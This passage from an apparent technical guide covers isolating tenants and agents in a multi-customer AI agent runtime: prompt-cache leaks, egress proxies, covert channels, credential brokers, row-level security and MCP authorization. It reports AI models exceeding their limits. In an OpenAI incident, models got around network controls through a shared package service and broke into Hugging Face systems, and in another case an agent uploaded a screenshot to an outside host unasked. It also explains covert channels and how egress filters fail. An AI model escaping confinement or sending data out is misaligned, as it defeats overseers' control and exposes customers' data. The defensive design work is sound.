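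Sharing reappeared when Fahey reached the same providers through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models using its own accounts. Groq reported cached text for every test prompt that a different OpenRouter user had sent first. OpenAI did so for only 4.8 percent of such prompts, and the evidence at Fireworks came from timing. The sharing stopped when users supplied their own provider keys. Fahey tested one model per provider, so other models may behave differently.

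The 50-customer crew has the same weakness as OpenRouter because it sends every customer's requests through one company account. The provider treats them as one organization and may let all 50 customers share a cache. An attack would be harder than in these tests, because customers don't control the beginning of the prompt and can't easily time one model response within a longer task. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) finds that the leak's strength also depends on the length of the shared text, the model's size, the hardware and how busy the system is.

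The runtime can prevent this by beginning each customer's prompts with a different secret string, because cached text must match from the first word. Customers then no longer share cached text, but the added cost is small. If all 50 prompts share 5,000 tokens of instructions, the provider has to process those instructions up to 49 more times whenever the cache expires. This adds about 44 cents at $2 per million tokens and the 90 percent discount that Fahey reports for OpenAI's cached text. Services with far more users may prefer the approach in *Mirage* (2026), which keeps the cache shared and disguises response times once a pattern of requests looks like probing.

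## Limiting network access and shared services

Prompt caches can leak information between customers who never contact each other, because those customers use the same service. This is an example of the confinement problem. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) defines it as the problem of running an untrusted program so that it cannot pass its caller's data to anyone else. A program that can't reach another directly may still pass it information through a service they both use.

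### The confinement problem

In Lampson's example, a customer gives data to a service, and the service's owner must not learn it. Even when the service is denied access to other files, it can leak the data by writing it to a file that the owner opens later, or by storing it until the owner calls the service. A leak is harder for the customer to notice than a wrong answer because it usually leaves no sign.

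A covert channel passes information through something that isn't meant to carry it. Suppose a translation service is allowed to send its owner only a bill. If it charges $10 for French texts and $11 for German ones, the owner can tell the language from the price. Lampson called the bill a "legitimate" channel, because the owner is supposed to receive it, and reserved "covert" for effects such as a program's load on the computer. Later writers often use "covert" for both, as *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) does.

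A message with *N* possible values can carry log₂ *N* bits. A bill with 1,024 possible amounts can carry 10 bits, and one with four fixed prices can carry only 2. A sales figure of up to a billion dollars takes about 30 bits, so the service would need three of the first kind of bill to leak it, or 15 of the second. Lampson suggested limiting capacity in this way as an easier alternative to closing a channel.

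Lampson's strictest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program to call any other program. This is impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can carry information. A more workable rule, transitivity, requires any program that a confined program calls to be either trusted or confined as well. For the 50-customer crew, this rule applies to every service that customer 17's sandbox can contact. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, so the aim is to have few channels and know what each can carry.

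### Controlling what leaves the sandbox

Egress is network traffic that leaves a sandbox. The safest starting point is to allow none, as in Anthropic's sample container. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a similar default for agents on Kubernetes. Under this default, sandboxes for model-written code typically get no internet access, and agents can contact only a name server, a gateway to their tools and the model. The paper gives no measurements, but the default suits this crew because most of the coder's scripts need only the files in the workspace.

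If a script needs the network, all its traffic should go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests and can refuse them. *Tracekit Box* notes that with Firecracker, the host controls exactly which channels a microVM has. Telling programs to use the proxy is not enough because, as Anthropic warns, some ignore the usual setting, including the built-in `fetch()` function of Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under strict policies, therefore uses a firewall to reject any traffic that bypasses the proxy, even from programs that the agent has started.

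A proxy that serves many tenants must also identify which sandbox sent each request. *Aegis OS* (2026) gives each sandbox a random token, so one agent can't use another's network permissions.

The proxy then needs a list of permitted destinations. Podala Narasimha recommends listing names rather than numeric addresses, because outside services change their addresses. The list in *Permission Denied* has 205 domains that developers commonly use. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training agents, describes narrower rules that also match the path and the type of request. Its machine-learning tasks can download packages and models but not datasets from Hugging Face, a restriction that is impossible to enforce with a list of domains alone. The rules can also change during a session. Setup runs under one policy, and before the agent's first command, the proxy closes all connections opened under that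 policy.

A proxy has to decrypt traffic to check URL paths. Anthropic's sandbox runtime doesn't decrypt it by default and relies on the host name that the program supplies, so Anthropic recommends a decrypting proxy where the risk is higher. The sandbox must then trust a certificate from the proxy, and somebody has to manage those certificates.

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into numeric addresses. It needs its own rule because each lookup sends a name chosen by the program to a server outside the sandbox. The simplest solution is for the proxy to look up the names of permitted destinations, so that the sandbox needs no name server. This is stricter than Podala Narasimha's design, which lets agents use the cluster's name server.

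The proxy should also refuse requests to internal addresses, because it usually runs inside the company's network and can reach systems that outsiders can't. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends blocking private addresses, internal names, administrative services and the cloud metadata service unless there is a clear need for them. The metadata service gives a virtual machine information about itself, which can include temporary credentials. Since a public-looking name can resolve to an internal address, the proxy has to check the address as well as the name.

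Internal services should require authentication even from callers on the same network. At Amazon, Yan and colleagues found that an unrelated program on their cluster could run commands inside sandboxes. The sandboxes' outgoing traffic was blocked, but nothing authenticated incoming requests. Each sandbox now requires its own token.

Finally, the proxy should log each request with the customer and session that made it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes using such logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks the company's coding agents and where the settings need adjusting. *Avalon-M1* has an audit mode that records what a policy would block without blocking it, which is a good way to test a policy before a crew depends on it.

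Blocking network traffic can change results as well as add delay. When Yan and colleagues tested 500 code changes known to be correct, 11 received different verdicts with outgoing traffic blocked. Rules for both incoming and outgoing traffic also raised the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds, a small delay for a sandbox that lasts a whole session.

More seriously, a live check at Amazon found that all six sandboxes labeled as having no outgoing access could reach the internet, because only one modified version of the software installed the rules that block access. The service now applies the label only when it also installs those rules.

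Most of this evidence comes from teams describing their own systems. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only one paper under network egress control. The individual steps are old and well understood, but few independent studies have measured how well they work together for agents.

### An allowed domain is not an allowed recipient

A list of allowed domains controls which servers a sandbox can contact, but not who receives the data. The reporter needs access to the company's mail provider, and through that one domain it can email anyone. A code-hosting site holds the company's private projects, but any stranger can also open an account there. Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to every domain on its list.

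Pirch and colleagues therefore recommend filtering by application as well as by network, for example by limiting which accounts a messaging tool may contact. The limits have to cover browsing, mail, shell commands and every other outbound channel, or an attacker will use one that is unrestricted. Of the four agents they examined, only NemoClaw filtered traffic this broadly.

Inspecting outgoing content is a weaker substitute for limiting network access. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) notes that agents send free text many times per session, and sometimes images and audio, which can hide even more data. The paper concludes that no content classifier can reliably separate ordinary speech from data encoded as sound without false alarms.

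Limiting capacity doesn't help much either when the permitted message is long. A 2,000-character email takes up 16,000 bits in the usual encoding, enough for more than 500 of the 30-bit sales figures. Fixing the recipient works better for the reporter. The runtime can take the address from customer 17's account settings and let the model write only the subject and text. A successful injection could still put false figures in the summary, but it could not send the summary to a stranger.

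The researcher is harder to restrict because it has to open pages that nobody listed in advance, and even a request to read a page carries an address that the model wrote. Podala Narasimha uses a rule of thumb from earlier writers that serious harm usually requires a session to combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data or actions, and a way to communicate outside or change something. Removing any one of them limits the damage.

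The researcher could therefore collect its web pages first and lose web access before the session loads any sales figures. This works for comparing the figures with published industry data. If the figures determine what to search for, the company has to either restrict the researcher to a narrow list of sites or have a person approve each search.

| Tool | What it needs from the network | Rule for customer 17's session |
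|---|---|---|
| `run_script` | Packages, at most | Package mirror only |
| `query_sales` | The database | Runs outside the sandbox, with no other destination |
| `fetch_page` | Public web pages | Read requests only, before the session loads private data |
| `send_mail` | The mail provider | Recipients from the customer's settings |

### Every permitted service must be trusted or confined

By Lampson's transitivity rule, a company has to trust any permitted service that it doesn't confine. The model provider is the easiest to overlook, because every prompt goes there. *Kairos* (2026), which places a monitor around an entire agent, treats the connection to the provider as internal and explicitly assumes that the provider is not working with the attacker. Running the model inside the isolated environment would remove that assumption, but most companies will reasonably prefer a contract with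 a provider.

Long lists make trust harder to justify. If each of *n* services has an independent chance *p* of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one compromise is about 5 percent for five services, 18 percent for 20, and 87 percent for 205. Real services aren't equally risky, one company may run several of the domains, and not every compromise would affect this crew. But the calculation is still a reason to remove any destination that no current task uses.

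The company often can't confine outside services, but it can confine the ones it runs by controlling what data each one keeps, who can write to it and which addresses it can contact.

### Mirrors, caches, queues and tool servers

Crews tend to share four kinds of internal service. A package mirror is a local copy of a public collection of software packages. A web cache keeps copies of pages so that later requests for them don't have to go out to the internet again. A message queue holds messages from one program until another collects them. A tool server offers tools to agents over a network, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to discover and call tools.

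| Service | Read-only for sandboxes | One per tenant | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Approved packages only; new ones wait for review | Each customer can add packages, at the cost of more storage and upkeep | One customer's upload can run in another's sandbox |
| Web cache | Saved pages that may be out of date | Fresh pages, but up to 50 downloads of the same page | Fewest downloads, but customers may learn what others fetched |
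| Message queue | The runtime posts jobs, and agents cannot reply | Agents exchange messages within one customer's work | An agent can read or post messages for any customer |
| MCP tool server | Cannot change records, but may expose everyone's | Holds access for one customer | Holds access for all 50 customers |

A read-only mirror is the best choice for most teams, since few customers need private packages. However, some mirrors called "read-only" can still download a missing package when a sandbox asks for it. Such a mirror has its own internet access, and its contents depend on what sandboxes request. It is safer to have a separate program fetch approved packages on a schedule and to give the mirror no route to the internet.

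Reach understates the importance of a package mirror. Its direct count is 0 because it holds no tenant's data. But if someone replaces a popular package on the mirror, the replacement will run in the sandbox of every customer who installs it, and could eventually read or change all 200 pairs.

A read-only collection of web pages works when the crew keeps using the same public reports. For live browsing, each tenant should have its own cache or none, because a shared cache has the same timing weakness as a shared prompt cache. A shared cache could also serve one customer's logged-in page to another if its caching rules are wrong. With 50 customers, the extra downloads add little load. The operator of a service with a million customers might share copies of public pages only, and accept that response times reveal a little about what others have read.

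A message queue is of little use if agents can't write to it, so the practical choice is whether customers share a queue or each get their own. Separate queues take little extra work, because one queue server can usually hold many named queues. The server must enforce the separation by giving each session a password that opens only its customer's queue. If every agent can read every queue and is only told to ignore messages labeled for other customers, the labels protect those messages no better than an instruction in the system prompt would.

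MCP tool servers need the most care because they often run outside the agent's sandbox and hold passwords. Anthropic recommends this placement because it lets an agent use a service without seeing the credential, but it also means the sandbox doesn't restrict the server. Pirch and colleagues found that IronClaw runs tools in a WebAssembly sandbox when the agent calls them directly, but not when it calls them through an MCP server.

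A tool server can also influence the agent. Podala Narasimha's threat model includes a malicious or compromised server that can plant instructions at any time in its tool descriptions or responses. A company should therefore decide which servers its agents may use and review changes to their tool descriptions, as it would with any third-party code.

As with memory stores, separate `query_sales` servers reduce the reach from 50 customers to 1 only if each server has its own limited-access password. A shared server can come close to this if it keeps no data between calls and each call includes the customer's own limited-access credential. One shared server is fine for a tool that looks up public exchange rates.

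### A shared package service at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around network controls during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face. In a technical report that August, OpenAI wrote that each run had its own container and that the company controlled the network separately. Packages came from an internal mirror so that containers would not contact public package repositories directly. This design was careful by most teams' standards, but agents in separate containers shared a package service and a credential for it. That service became both a channel between them and a way out to the internet.

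The first repair was too narrow. On July 5 and 6, after an outage had revealed that the service was compromised, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads and restricted the requests that agents could make. Removing the credential was sensible, but many agents could still use the same service, which kept its own connection to the internet. By July 8, agents could again use it to communicate with each other and to reach the internet. In Lampson's terms, OpenAI had trusted a service it could not rely on instead of confining it.

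The later changes dealt with the structure. From July 20, OpenAI required virtual-machine sandboxes for everything in this research environment and at first denied all outgoing traffic. It then removed the package service from the environment altogether. The longer-term design has four main parts:

- High-risk or untrusted code from models must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
- Two separate layers limit the network, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster.
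- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still contact.
- Neither a workload nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network limits.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes network changes intended to ensure that compromising a single workload or supporting service is not enough to gain access to the internet or other internal networks. High-risk workloads can no longer reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a cached service for specific tasks. By late August, some research was resuming under the new controls, while other workloads still needed upgrades.

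The case is strong evidence that separate containers do not confine agents that share a service. It is weaker evidence of how often this would happen with an ordinary crew of agents, because the models were unusually capable and were working on security tasks with their normal safeguards off. In a later test, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. A company that keeps those safeguards on should expect fewer attempts, but other people's agents and planted instructions could still lead to attacks on the shared service.

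How much a second network layer helps depends on whether it fails independently of the first. If each layer fails in 1 percent of attacks and the failures are unrelated, both fail in 0.01 percent. If one administrator account or settings file controls both, a single mistake can disable them together, and both may fail in close to 1 percent of attacks.

The 50-customer company can build a modest version with standard cloud features. Its sandboxes have no network connection except a channel to the proxy, and the cloud provider's firewall separately blocks all other traffic from the machines that run them. The accounts that run the sandboxes have no permission to edit the firewall. Both layers still let traffic through to the proxy, so a flaw in the proxy could defeat both. The proxy should therefore run on its own machine, store no customer files, and have a firewall that blocks it from reaching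 the company's internal systems.

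## Giving each tool call the right user's authority

Network rules can limit `query_sales` to the company's database, but not to customer 17's rows. The tool logs in with a service account, a login for a program rather than a person, and that account can read all 50 customers' sales. If the model writes customer 23's number in the call instead, even a perfect sandbox lets the unauthorized query through, because the tool is allowed to query the database.

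### The confused deputy

This problem got its name from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler was in a directory called SYSX and recorded usage statistics in a file there, so engineers gave it permission to write to files in that directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system checked the compiler's permission rather than the user's, so the compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

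Blocking the billing file's name would not solve the problem, because other sensitive files in SYSX would remain exposed, and blocking the whole directory would stop people who have a right to write there. The output code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the compiler received its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, but no way to specify which one to use for a particular file.

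In the 50-customer crew, `query_sales` corresponds to the compiler, its service account to the extra permission, and `customer_id` to the file name. The crew is worse off in one respect, because the model writes the customer number after reading web pages and emails, so a stranger without an account can influence it. At Tymshare, somebody with an account had to type the name of the billing file.

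### Access lists, capabilities and tokens

One remedy is to check an access list against the real user. The database would look up whether customer 17, not `query_sales`, may read these rows. This works well unless the tool also needs authority of its own. Suppose `query_sales` records each query in a billing table that customers must not edit. It can't write the record if it runs as customer 17, but if it runs as itself, it can also read customer 23's sales.

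Tymshare had the same difficulty and added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities. Some applications soon needed more than two, and the change only covered permissions for files. Hardy recalls that the rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and give their holder the right to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler. UT Austin's lecture notes *Confused Deputy* give the file descriptor as an everyday example. For the crew, the runtime could give `query_sales` one connection that reads only customer 17's sales and another that only adds billing records, so the model would not have to supply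 a customer number and could not get it wrong.

Capabilities are safest when the kernel keeps the real references and programs can't forge them. Over a network, a capability is usually a string that anyone who copies it can use. This is a serious weakness for agents, because tool results enter the model's input and often the logs. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* covers a common case, in which a tool server returns a handle, such as a shopping cart's number, and the model passes it back in later calls. Servers must not treat possession of the handle as proof of identity. They should store the cart under both the handle and a user ID taken from a verified login. Holding the reference is then no longer enough to use it, as it would be in a pure capability system, but this is the right choice for any reference the model can see.

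The third remedy is a short-lived token issued for one user and one task. It names the user, as an access list does, and carries a right, as a capability does. Most such tokens follow OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to someone's account without the password. A token for customer 17's query could contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | Customer 17 | Whose authority the token carries |
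| `act` | The researcher agent | Who is using it |
| `aud` | The sales service | The only service that should accept it |
| `scope` | `sales:read` | What it permits |
| `exp` | 60 seconds after issue | When it stops working |

The standard way to get a narrow token from a broader one is token exchange, defined in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020). A program sends a token it has received, along with its own credentials, to an authorization server. The server checks both and issues a new token for a different service. In the standard's main example, the new token lasts one minute.

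The new token can express impersonation, where it identifies only customer 17 to the receiving service, or delegation, where it also identifies the researcher as acting for customer 17. Delegation is better for a crew because the logs then distinguish what a customer did from what an agent did. A single token request that lists several services and several permissions covers every combination of them. If the crew requests "read" and "send" for the database and the mailbox together, it asks for four rights, including the right to read customer 17's mail. With two separate requests, it would ask only for the two rights it needs, to read the database and to send mail.

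| Remedy | Why customer 17's session can't read customer 23's rows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access list checked against the real user | Customer 17 isn't on the list for those rows | Awkward when a tool also needs its own authority |
| Capability | The tool has no reference to those rows | Anyone who copies a reference sent as text can use it |
| Short-lived token | The token names customer 17 | Somebody has to issue, renew and revoke tokens |

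A company can combine these approaches by using short-lived tokens, having the database check them against the rows, and keeping them away from the model.

### One request through a credential broker

A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that holds secrets and adds them to approved requests. Customer 17's sales query would pass through it as follows:

1. An employee of customer 17 logs in. The runtime starts a sandbox and registers its private channel with the broker as belonging to customer 17, along with the operations this session may use and the time it ends.
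2. The model requests `query_sales` with `quarter` 3. The tool no longer has a `customer_id` argument.
3. The sandbox sends the broker an unsigned request, which contains the quarter but no password, token or customer number.
4. The broker looks up the channel, which gives it customer 17. It checks that the session is still open and may read sales, and that the quarter is a number from 1 to 4.
5. The broker obtains a 60-second token for reading customer 17's sales, attaches it and forwards the request to the sales service.
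6. The sales service verifies the token and runs the query. The broker logs the request and returns the rows without the token.

The tenant's identity comes from the login in the first step, and nothing the model writes later can change it. If a script adds customer 23's number to the request, the broker should refuse the request and log it. Silently ignoring the number would be just as safe for customer 23, but the company would miss a sign of an injection or a bug. The reach of a `query_sales` call falls from 50 customers to 1.

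Anthropic recommends this arrangement and describes two ways to build it. In the first, the sandbox calls a custom tool, and a service outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request. In the second, ordinary programs in the sandbox send their traffic through a proxy that adds the secret. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, just as it does to check URL paths. A custom tool avoids that decryption and suits `query_sales`. The proxy is better for programs such as Git, which would otherwise need a new tool for each service.

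A broker is of little use if the sandbox contains a copy of the password. Anthropic warns that even a read-only project folder can hold saved Git logins, private keys or `.env` files with database passwords. The runtime should exclude such files when it mounts a customer's workspace.

The broker can act for all 50 customers, so it is also a potential confused deputy, and an attacker who took it over could reach up to 200 pairs. It should therefore be small, run no model and choose credentials only from its session records. It also has no way to check whether customer 17 wanted a permitted action. Willison (2025) discusses a demonstration in which text from an outsider's support ticket led an agent to act with an employee's legitimate access. Using the correct user's credentials doesn't prevent this, so the limits on recipients and web access are still necessary.

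### Row-level security in the database

The broker checks only the requests that pass through it. A mistake in the sales service, or a maintenance script that connects directly, could still run a query without a customer filter. Row-level security moves the filter into the database, which applies it to every ordinary query on the table. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, it takes a few lines:

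```sql
ALTER TABLE sales ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE sales FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_rows ON sales
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int);
```

For each request, the sales service begins a transaction, sets `app.customer_id` to the number in the verified token, and runs the query. Even `SELECT * FROM sales`, which normally returns the whole table, returns only customer 17's rows. If the service does not set the number, the query fails with an error instead of returning everyone's sales.

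Whether these policies apply depends on which account runs the query. PostgreSQL exempts a table's owner unless the developer adds the `FORCE` line, and it always exempts superusers, the accounts with full administrative rights. If a team tests with an ordinary account but deploys with a superuser account, the policies won't apply in production.

A connection pool reuses each database connection for many customers in turn. If the service sets the customer number for the whole connection, customer 17's number could still be there when customer 23's request arrives. `SET LOCAL` avoids this because its effect ends with the transaction.

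These lines are enough for `query_sales`, which runs a fixed query. They don't protect against a script that can write its own database commands, because the script can set `app.customer_id` to 23. If the coder needs that freedom, each customer should have a separate database login, and the policy should compare each row with the login name. The script can't change that name without another password. Fifty logins are easy to manage, but a service with 50,000 customers would probably do better to keep free-form queries away from the shared database.

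### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many of an agent's tools run on other companies' servers, so agents need a common way to pass on a user's authority. The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), released on July 28, 2026, defines one based on OAuth. Its rules affect a lot of software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits.

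In Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the agent's client first calls a tool server without a token. The server rejects the call and indicates where to get a token and, ideally, which permissions the call needs. The user signs in with the authorization server and approves the access. The client then receives a token and sends it with every request to that tool server.

Two rules limit what a stolen or misdirected token can do. The client must name the tool server when it requests the token, and the server must reject any token not issued for it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that a tool server must not pass a client's token on to another service. To call a project-management system for the user, for example, the server needs a separate token for that system.

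*Token passthrough violates MCP specification* makes the case for passing tokens through despite the ban. It comes from rmcp-openapi-server, a project that turns existing web services into MCP tools, and argues that passthrough lets the service behind the tool see the actual user and apply its existing rules, whereas most services don't support delegation. Passthrough does avoid Hardy's problem, because the final service checks the real user. But it requires a token that works in more than one place, so an attacker who compromises one tool server can use its customers' tokens elsewhere. Model Context Protocol also warns that passthrough can bypass a tool server's own limits and make logs show the wrong caller.

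Token exchange would keep the user's identity and restrict each token to one service, but both sides have to support it. Pan (2026) observes in *OAuth in MCP* that the protocol forbids passthrough but leaves developers to work out how a tool server should act for a user at other services, and that companies currently improvise this step.

The protocol also leaves a good deal optional. A tool server doesn't have to use authorization, and one that runs as a local process is supposed to read its credentials from environment variables, as the crew's original tools did. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) found that many implementations leave out authentication, and that those with it often don't distinguish reading from changing or deleting. That report came out in May, but the July rules still only recommend short-lived tokens.

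A token for the right user can also be much too broad. The NSA gives the example of GitHub's tool server, where users gave it access to all their repositories, private and public, when a task might need only one. Support for MCP authorization therefore doesn't show that a server's tools follow least privilege, so it is worth asking which permissions the server offers.

### Asana's exposure of data across customers

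Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on May 1, 2025, so that customers could use their Asana data from AI applications. On June 4, the company discovered that a bug in the server could show one organization's data to users in another. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) lists tasks, project details, comments and uploaded files among the data potentially exposed, and reports that no outside attacker caused the exposure.

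Asana wrote in a statement quoted by UpGuard, a security company, that it "took the MCP server down to investigate" as soon as it discovered the flaw, and that it then promptly fixed the bug in its code. Lyons reports in The Register that the server was offline from June 5 to June 17.

Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the bug leaked data for about a month before it was fixed. According to UpGuard, Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the server, so the 1,000 may be most or all of the customers who had tried it.

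Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error, so outsiders can't tell which check failed. The incident is still a good example of separation failing above the sandbox, because the server was built to read many customers' data and a sandbox around it would have allowed those reads. Row-level security might have helped if a query had lacked a customer filter, but not if the server had attached the wrong customer's identity to a request, since the database would then have returned that customer's rows as designed.

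Asana also did not notify customers until June 16, twelve days after the discovery. A copy of its status notice in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) describes the shutdown only as maintenance, so customers watching the status page had no reason to check their logs.

Asana now instructs users to sign in with their own accounts through OAuth, and customers on its top plans can allow or block particular applications. These controls help limit who connects, but keeping customers apart after that still depends on code inside the server.

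### Long jobs with no user present

Per-user tokens seem impractical for long, unattended work. Suppose an employee of customer 17 asks for a sales report to be compiled overnight, then goes home. A 60-second token expires almost at once, and nobody is there to approve another. Approvals are tedious even during the day. If each of the 50 customers has ten employees who use five tool servers, they face 2,500 sign-ins. In June 2026 the Model Context Protocol project acknowledged that this friction leads companies to adopt fragile workarounds. A likely example is a single all-powerful service account.

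When the employee approves the job, the authorization server can also issue a refresh token, which the broker stores and uses to replace expired access tokens without involving the employee again. The broker needs an access token only when a tool call arrives, so a job with 200 calls uses at most 200 short-lived tokens. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that companies have handled background work this way for years.

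However, the refresh token is itself a long-lived secret. The broker stores one for every employee with a scheduled job, and a thief could use them until somebody revoked them. Renewal can also continue after an employee has left the company. Authorization servers don't have to issue refresh tokens, so some services will still require a person to sign in again.

Narrowed delegation limits what a stolen credential can do. The employee approves a broad but bounded task, and the broker exchanges that approval for a separate, narrow token at each step, such as reading sales or sending one email. Revocation is delayed here too, because token exchange doesn't link the new token to the old one. If customer 17 withdraws its approval at noon, a one-minute token issued just before then normally works until 12:01, and a one-hour token until 1 p.m.

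The standards for delegation are also incomplete. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard from April, explains that existing specifications don't define one consistent way to show, across different kinds of token, that an agent is acting for a person. Permissions can also build up during a job. When an MCP client needs a new permission, it requests all its earlier ones again too, so a job that began with `sales:read` may finish with far more permissions than its last step needs. Using separate tokens for separate tasks prevents this. If an unattended job needs a permission that nobody approved, it should stop and wait for a person.

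Large organizations can reduce approvals through the protocol's Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which became stable in June. An administrator approves a tool server once, and employees get access according to their existing groups and roles. Between companies, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the client asks the employer's identity provider (the service that manages its logins) for a grant and exchanges it for a token at the other company, with no consent screen in a browser. Every customer needs a compatible identity provider, but Okta was the only one supported at launch, so the 50-customer company could not rely on this for everyone.

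The objection is strongest against tokens for individual employees and much weaker against separate credentials for each customer. A nightly report often belongs to customer 17 as an organization, not to the person who set it up. The company can give that job its own service account, which may read customer 17's sales and send email from that customer's mailbox to fixed recipients. The account's reach is 2, and it keeps working when an employee leaves. However, the company can no longer tell from the logs which person was behind each action, and anyone who can edit the job can use its access, so the company should restrict who may edit it. Requests from a logged-in employee should still use that employee's own authority.

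## Separating the agents and tools inside one crew

Limiting credentials to customer 17 protects customer 23, but it doesn't separate the researcher, coder and reporter agents that work for customer 17. If all three can use every credential for that customer, a web page that misleads the researcher can also cause it to send an email. Operating-system developers had a similar problem with large programs that needed high privileges for only a few tasks.

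### A small privileged process and a large unprivileged one

OpenSSH is a program for logging in to remote computers. Its server has to use the machine's private key and start programs as any user, so it once ran entirely with administrator rights. A bug anywhere in the server, even in the code that decompressed network traffic, could give a stranger control of the machine.

*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes the remedy, privilege separation. A small monitor process keeps the administrator rights, and a larger child process handles everything that arrives from the network. Until a user has logged in, the child runs under an otherwise unused account and can access only an empty folder. The child sends the monitor a request for anything that needs more rights, and the monitor checks the request before acting on it.

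The child never receives the private key. It sends data to the monitor and gets back a signature. The monitor accepts only requests that belong to the current stage of a login. At first the child can request only key-exchange settings and one signature. It can then look up a user name, and it can try a password only after that. If the child sends any other request, the monitor shuts down. After a successful login, a new child process gets only that user's rights.

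Provos and colleagues made the change by altering about 2 percent of the existing code and adding about 3,000 lines. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767. About two thirds of the code then ran without special privileges, so they estimate that two thirds of new bugs would give an attacker no extra rights, if bugs are spread evenly through the code. The design also limited the damage from several real flaws, including some that nobody knew about when it was built, which is better evidence than the estimate.

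### Grants for the three agents

In the 50-customer crew, the credential broker can act as the monitor and the agents as its unprivileged children. Each agent then needs its own grant, a list of what it may use:

| Agent | Tools | Network | Customer data | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | `fetch_page` | Public web, read requests only | None | 0 |
| Coder | `run_script`, `query_sales` | None, apart from a channel to the broker | Workspace files and sales rows | 2 |
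| Reporter | `send_mail` | None, apart from a channel to the broker | The finished summary and the right to send from the mailbox | 1 |

The researcher reads the web but holds no secrets, the coder has no network access, and the reporter can send mail but can't run code. The runtime keeps the agents' memory and stores only reviewed notes in it.

The main change from the original crew is that the researcher loses `query_sales`. It never receives sales figures, so it no longer has to give up web access before the session loads them. The customer's request can also contain private details, so the runtime should give the researcher only the public part of the question.

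The coder may still need software packages. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent runtime that handles this with a staged build. One step downloads packages and can read only public lists of what the project needs, while the steps that build and run the code have no network access.

The broker can also allow different calls at different stages of the work, as OpenSSH's monitor does. It could refuse `send_mail` until the coder has finished, then allow one message per session. A compromised reporter could then send the customer at most one bad summary per session.

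Splitting a crew into more agents doesn't help if each keeps the same rights. *AuthorityLens* (2026) distinguishes authority replication, which adds agents that can each cause an outcome alone, from authority separation, which requires several agents to act together. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of taking over each agent. If any one of the three can both read sales figures and send them out, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent. If a leak requires both the coder and the reporter, the chance falls to 0.01 percent. This assumes the two takeovers are independent, which they usually aren't, because the agents may run on the same model and the reporter reads what the coder wrote.

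### One sandbox for the crew, for each agent or for each tool

Grants also depend on the sandbox, because the broker identifies a caller by its channel. If all three agents share one sandbox and one channel, the broker can't distinguish their requests, and a script from the coder gets the rights of all three. The table uses the earlier microVM figures of 5 MB of overhead and 256 MB of memory per guest, and assumes all 50 customers have a session open.

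| One sandbox for each | Sandboxes per session | Highest reach | Memory for 50 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | 1 | 3 | 13 GB |
| Agent | 3 | 2 | 39 GB |
| Tool | 4 | 1, plus any results passed in | 52 GB |

A shared sandbox is the easiest to work with, since the agents can leave files for one another. If each agent has its own sandbox, the runtime has to copy results between them, but it can check what it copies. Giving each tool its own sandbox adds little for this crew, because `query_sales` and `send_mail` do their work in services outside the sandbox. Separating tools is more useful when one agent has both a browser and a code runner, since a flaw in the browser would otherwise expose the files that scripts use.

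Perot and Chen show that each of an agent's tools can have its own sandbox. In their gVisor set-up, one of the three agents had separate sandboxes for its browser, web crawler and code execution. They describe the set-up as a demonstration that makes no practical sense. The set-up also shows why a sandbox needs network rules. When one agent couldn't display a screenshot in its own interface, it uploaded the picture to a temporary image-hosting service without anyone telling it to. The screenshot was of a public website, but a page of customer data could have left the sandbox in the same way.

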